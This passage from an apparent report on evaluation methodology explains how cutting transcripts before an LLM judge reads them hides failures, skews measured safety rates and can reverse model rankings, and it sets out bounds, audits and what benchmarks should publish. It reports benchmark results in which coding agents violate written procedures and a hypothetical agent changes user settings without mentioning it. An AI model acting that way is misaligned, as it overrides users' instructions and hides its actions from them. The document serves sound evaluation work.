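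*TRACE Bench* (2026), which grades role-play conversations against checklists, shows how to measure what a given cut would remove from a judge's input. It cut 95 conversations of 102 messages to their first few messages and recomputed the state of 1,112 checklist items at each length.

| Messages kept | Completed | Failed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 574 | 5 | 533 |
| 25 | 637 | 8 | 467 |
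| 47 | 712 | 14 | 386 |
| 102 | 796 | 24 | 292 |

The first 47 messages cover 89% of the final number of completed items but only 58% of the failures. The 58% is rough because there were only 24 failures. A designer who looked only at successes would still have chosen a limit that hides many of the failures.

### What annotators should record

Annotators who judge whether a transcript contains a violation should record the message number of the passage that decided it. They have usually found that passage already, so this takes little extra work. If the claim is that something never happened, they should record the range of messages it covers, such as everything before the refund. A program can then list the items that would lose evidence under any proposed input limit, before anyone runs the judge.

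Annotators and the judge should read the same text. If they can't, the benchmark should report the difference, because a judge that sees only part of a transcript can still match the annotators' label by luck. In the evaluation with the missing tool calls, annotators labeled the complete runs. As Xia and colleagues point out, a judge that flagged a blank step the annotators had labeled "wrong" had not necessarily detected the error.

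Re-judging can also miss lucky guesses. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the smaller judge decided 43 claims without the relevant evidence, and 33 of those verdicts matched its verdicts with sufficient evidence. For the larger judge, 17 of 21 matched. A check for flipped verdicts would have missed all 50.

Guesses can look accurate when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose an input limit removes the decisive passage from 100 transcripts, 30 of which contain a violation. A judge that always answers "no violation" matches 70 of the 100 labels. The benchmark should therefore report accuracy separately for the items whose decisive passage reached the judge.

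Another safeguard is to score the judge's reason as well as its verdict. Shah and colleagues tested whether judges noticed citations of replaced internet standards, and counted a catch only if the judge named the document and said that a newer one had replaced it. They also paired each faulty answer with the same answer dated before the replacement existed, which made the answer correct. In their pilot, one open model would have looked excellent on the faulty answers alone because it flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date.

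### Test items that depend on late text

Such pairs can also test for truncation. The designer takes a long transcript in which an agent asks whether to delete some files, and writes two versions of the user's reply, "yes, go ahead" and "no, leave them". The agent deletes the files in both. If the reply is missing from the judge's input, the two prompts are identical, so the judge can't reliably get both right. The benchmark should count a pair as correct only if both verdicts are correct.

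The designer should place the changed message at several depths, including the last few messages, the middle, and just past each known limit. Some pairs should differ only at the end of a long tool result. Natural transcripts may contain too few of these cases. In TRACE Bench, the number of completed items reached 72% of its final value within the first 13 of 102 messages, so a judge that read only the opening could still appear accurate on most items.

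### A verdict for missing evidence

A judge needs a way to report that it has read too little to give a verdict. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its grading of 86 tests of whether coding agents follow written procedures. One procedure requires an agent to delete patients' notes after processing them. The grader, which is a program rather than an LLM, looks for signs of a violation in the agent's files and commands, then for signs that the agent followed the procedure. If it finds neither, it returns "inconclusive".

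The last column of the table shows how high or low the share of unsafe runs could be, depending on what happened in the inconclusive ones.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Inconclusive | Possible unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29.8% | 70.2% | 0.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.7% | 57.0% | 9.3% | 57.0% to 66.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 36.0% | 53.5% | 10.5% | 53.5% to 64.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 44.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% | 43.0% to 55.8% |
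| GPT-5.3-Codex | 32.6% | 39.5% | 27.9% | 39.5% to 67.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 35.1% to 70.2% |

Opus 4.7 has the fewest confirmed violations, but more than a third of its runs are inconclusive, so it could be safer than Sonnet 4.6 or much less safe. If the grader had counted inconclusive runs as safe, Opus 4.7 would have ranked first.

An "inconclusive" verdict can also mean that the grader was too strict. In a follow-up with clearer procedures, four runs changed from "violation" to "inconclusive". People who read the runs found that the agent had avoided the unsafe action but hadn't used a phrase or produced a file that the grader required.

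The order of the checks also affects the verdict. In a test of 16 runs, six contained signs of both a violation and compliance. Checking for violations first gave an unsafe rate of 37.5%, checking for compliance first gave 18.8%, and calling mixed runs inconclusive gave zero. Chen and colleagues check for violations first because those signs were mostly actions, such as a forbidden command, while the signs of compliance were often just words.

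This order is safe for violations that are actions. But some of SLBench's violation signs are absences, such as a handover file without a schedule number. A copy truncated before the number would show the same sign, so a grader should confirm that a file is complete before treating anything as missing.

LLM judges don't reliably use a third verdict. In *Cherry-pick Override*, judges answered "not enough evidence" on only 69% of the claims where that was the correct label. When judges read runs without the tool calls, up to each of 30 wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 5 answered "cannot decide" at least once on 17 of the steps, while three other judges did so on only 3 to 6.

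In the clearest cases, software can override the judge. If the judge's verdict is that something never happened, and the program that built the prompt cut any text from the range that claim covers, the program can record "not enough evidence" instead. The benchmark should report the share of these cases separately, because counting them as negatives hides the truncation.

Some questions don't need an LLM judge. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, gave an LLM judge the transcripts of runs that included 27 safety violations, and the judge missed 12. When it was also given the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean runs, up from none. Claw-Eval therefore uses code for every criterion that its designers could write as a rule, and code can also read a log of any length.

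### How one limit can reverse a ranking

Applying the same limit to every model can be unfair, because some models write more than others. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, limited every model's output to 7,168 tokens. About 12% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers reached the limit, but none of GPT-4o's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. The logging limits in the Indian financial benchmark also had uneven effects.

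Suppose a judge looks for agents that change a user's settings without mentioning it. Agent A does this in 20% of its transcripts and agent B in 15%, so B is better. The judge reads only the first 12,000 characters of each transcript. A writes briefly and exceeds this limit in 10% of its transcripts, while B explains every step and exceeds it in 40%. For simplicity, assume that each agent's true rate is the same in its long and short transcripts, and that the judge is always right about the short ones.

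If the judge reports a violation in a share *q* of the truncated transcripts, A's measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × *q*, and B's is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × *q*.

| Share of truncated transcripts that the judge flags | A's measured rate | B's measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 29% |
| 100% | 28% | 49% |

Above 30%, the worse agent comes out ahead. A figure that high is quite likely here, because an agent often mentions its changes in its closing message, which the judge doesn't see. If the judge instead gives agents the benefit of the doubt, B's lead grows from 5 points to 9, which is also wrong.

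Dropping the truncated transcripts would give the correct rates in this example, but only because long and short transcripts have the same violation rate. If B broke the rule in 5% of its short transcripts and 30% of its long ones, its overall rate would still be 15%, but dropping the long ones would lower the measured rate to 5%.

Dropping items separately for each model also means the models are no longer tested on the same items. *LatentMD* excluded cut answers, and left one wordy model out of its main comparison because 19.2% of its answers had hit the limit. Comparing models only on the items that stayed whole for all of them keeps the test the same, but can discard much of the data. If twelve models each lose a random 5% of items, only 54% of the items remain.

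Such a subset can also miss other effects of the original setup. In the Indian financial benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Distill still came last under text matching on the uncut questions. When the author ran eleven of the models again and saved complete answers, it came second. Other settings had changed too, so the change in rank doesn't measure the effect of truncation, but it shows that filtering old records can't replace collecting complete ones.

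### Bounds on the true rate

Even without re-judging, the share of truncated items limits how wrong a reported rate can be. Let *t* be the share of transcripts that lost text and *p* the positive rate among the rest, and assume for now that the judge is right about those. The complete transcripts contribute *p*(1 − *t*) to the overall rate. The truncated ones contribute *t* times their own true rate, which is unknown but must be between 0 and 1. The overall rate therefore satisfies:

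*p*(1 − *t*) ≤ true rate ≤ *p*(1 − *t*) + *t*

If 30% of transcripts lost text and the judge found violations in 10% of the others, the true rate is between 7% and 37%. The range is always as wide as *t*, the share of transcripts that lost text. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives bounds for labels produced by LLMs and traces bounds of this general kind to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995.

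In the earlier example, the true rate for A would be between 18% and 28%, and for B between 9% and 49%. These ranges overlap, so the data don't show which agent is better. Reporting only the rates from the complete transcripts, 20% and 15%, would have hidden that uncertainty.

The visible text of the truncated transcripts can narrow the range. If the claim is that something occurred, a transcript whose visible text proves it is a positive, whatever the missing text contains. If the judge finds such proof in 8% of the truncated transcripts, the lower bound rises from 7% to 9.4%, because 8% of 30% is 2.4%. If the claim is that something never occurred, a transcript whose visible text shows it occurring cannot be a positive. If the judge finds this in 70% of the truncated transcripts, at most 30% of them can be positives, and the upper bound falls from 37% to 16%.

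Re-judging a random sample of the truncated transcripts with their full text narrows the range much more. Suppose 300 of 1,000 transcripts are truncated, and the judge finds violations in 20% of the sample. The best estimate of the overall rate is then 7% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, using 95% confidence intervals for the violation rate among truncated transcripts (Wilson's method, which works well for small samples).

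| Truncated transcripts re-judged | Violations found | Range for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7% to 37% |
| 20 | 4 | 9.4% to 19.5% |
| 60 | 12 | 10.5% to 16.5% |
| 150 | 30 | 11.3% to 15.1% |
| 300 | 60 | 13% |

Most of the narrowing comes from the first 20 transcripts, which reduce the width from 30 points to about 10. They must be a random sample of all truncated transcripts, not just of the positives.

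The ranges also assume that verdicts on complete transcripts are correct, which they often aren't. If people have checked a sample of those verdicts, the designer can adjust *p* for the judge's error rates:

corrected *p* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it clears. Correcting for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% lowers a measured violation rate of 10% to 5.9%, and the original range of 7% to 37% becomes 4.1% to 34.1%. The correction shifts the range without narrowing it, because it doesn't recover the missing text.

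### A truncation audit that doesn't carry over

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose a quicker check. They used nine models' answers to estimate the difficulty of each test question they had built, so they needed to know whether output limits had distorted those answers. For each model and type of test, they multiplied the share of answers that hit the limit by the difference in pass rate between those answers and the rest. They flagged any result with an absolute value of 0.04 or more.

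Only one of the 36 combinations was flagged. Qwen3-30B-A3B hit the limit in 22.9% of its answers to harmful requests, and those answers passed 44 percentage points less often. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.10. The answers hit the limit because the model got stuck repeating stacked accent marks, and it would probably have filled a larger limit too.

Wang and colleagues describe the product as an upper bound on how far truncation could have moved the pass rate. But the product is correct only if the truncated answers, once complete, would have passed as often as the others; otherwise the true effect can be larger or smaller. Their conclusion is still mostly safe, because in 28 of the 36 combinations fewer than 4% of answers hit the limit, so the pass rate could not have moved by 0.04 whatever the complete answers contained. Seven of the other eight passed the audit only under the assumption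 of equal pass rates.

The audit covers output truncation, where the judge at least reads everything the model wrote. The assumption is harder to defend for input truncation. Here are two invented cases in which a limit cuts 30% of the transcripts.

| | Pass rate, complete transcripts | Pass rate, truncated transcripts | The same transcripts in full | Audit result | Real effect on the pass rate |
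|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge assumes success when evidence is missing | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.18 |
| Longer tasks are harder | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0.12 | 0 |

The audit misses the first case completely and raises a false alarm on the second. The first is more worrying, because a judge that falls back on its usual answer will produce similar pass rates with and without the evidence. So the bound doesn't hold for input truncation.

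A correct bound on the effect is the share of truncated transcripts multiplied by the larger of their measured pass rate and one minus that rate. In the first case this is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is above the real effect of 0.18. This bound is wide, and re-judging a sample is the way to tighten it.

### What to publish

A reader can do these calculations only if the benchmark publishes the numbers they need.

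| What to publish | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Every length limit, from the logging code to the server, and which part of the text it removes | Work out which kinds of claim are unsupported |
| The share of transcripts that lost text, for each model | Calculate bounds and check the ranking |
| Results on the items that stayed whole for every model | See whether the main finding needs the truncated items |
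| Flips with the full text and flips on repetition, in both directions | Separate the effect of the missing text from chance |
| The share of "not enough evidence" verdicts, for each model | Avoid mistaking missing evidence for good behaviour |

Im sets a good example by publishing both of the judge's limits and explaining how they work. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a benchmark on detecting money laundering, reports the other important number, how many samples were cut. In an audit of 1,000 samples of models' reasoning, the judges' text window cut 400. Readers can therefore see that the missing text could leave a range of up to 40 percentage points around any overall rate, which they would not have guessed from the judges' fairly high agreement.

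### Auditing benchmarks that already exist

LLMs can help find flaws in published benchmarks. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wrote four scanners, which are prompts that make an LLM search transcripts for one kind of flaw each: answers that the agent could look up, broken tools, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. People then checked a sample of the results. The scanners found real problems in several well-known benchmarks, including CORE-Bench, where the label an agent was supposed to read off a finished plot was already in the plotting code.

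Performance varied widely. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the guessing problems and cleared 86% of the transcripts that had no such problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the tool failures. Some false alarms came from missing context, as they do when input is truncated. For example, the scanner for broken tools flagged missing software packages in CORE-Bench, although installing them is part of the task.

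Truncation was not among the four flaws, and it would be hard to detect with a scanner of this kind. The stored transcript may be complete and look normal even though the judge received only part of it, so an auditor also needs the prompts that were sent to the judge.

The study's sample-size calculations are useful for truncation, though, because they extend the 3/*n* rule for zero flips to an auditor who misses some flaws. If the auditor catches only a share *s* of the flawed transcripts and finds none among *n*, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*).

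A person who catches 80% of flaws has to read about 75 transcripts to rule out a flaw rate above 5%, and a scanner that catches half has to process about 120. Mohl and colleagues recommend about 200 transcripts for estimating a flaw rate. Measuring how many flaws a scanner catches takes about 100 confirmed examples, which could mean reading 1,000 transcripts if a tenth of them are flawed.

In the study, people checked up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark to find enough examples with less reading. Their results were then weighted to represent the whole set. An auditor could sample truncated and complete transcripts in the same way.

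Mohl and colleagues also describe earlier evidence for publishing full transcripts. An auditing tool called BenchGuard found 91.7% of the known flaws in one scientific benchmark when it had the transcripts and 83.3% when it didn't. On another benchmark, which supplied only summaries, the benefit was inconsistent.

### Whether the measures are worth their cost

Storing everything takes little space. Ten thousand transcripts of 150,000 tokens each take up about 6 gigabytes as plain text. Generating them again takes a lot of computing and is sometimes impossible. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, producing the transcripts took hours of computing, while grading them again took about 1,000 judge calls per model and a few minutes.

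Re-judging a sample is also affordable. At $3 per million input tokens, giving a judge 60 transcripts of 150,000 tokens each costs $27. In the example above, that would reduce the uncertainty from 30 percentage points to 6. Re-judging all 300 would cost $135.

Creating a new test item takes more tokens than rerunning an existing one. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,500 written procedures to produce SLBench's 86 tests, using about 1.2 million tokens per finished test, while rerunning a test takes only about 11,000. Pairs that differ in one late message should take far fewer than 1.2 million tokens to create, since the designer can edit existing transcripts, but a person still has to check that the edited version makes sense and has the right label.

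A third verdict costs no extra money, but it leaves fewer settled results. With 35.1% of Opus 4.7's runs inconclusive, SLBench provides much less information about that model than about GPT-5.5. That loss is acceptable if the evidence is missing, but not if the grader is too strict, so somebody should read a sample of the inconclusive runs to check.

A benchmark needs fewer of these precautions if it cuts few transcripts. If the judge is right about complete transcripts, truncation can change each model's rate by at most the share of its transcripts that were cut, and the gap between two models by at most the sum of their shares. Suppose two models are 5 points apart. If a limit cuts 0.5% of each model's transcripts, the gap can change by at most 1 point, so truncation can't reverse their order and the benchmark only needs to publish the limit and the two shares. If the limit cuts 10% of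 one model's transcripts and 40% of the other's, the gap can change by up to 50 points, so it is almost no evidence of which model's rate is higher until someone re-judges a sample.
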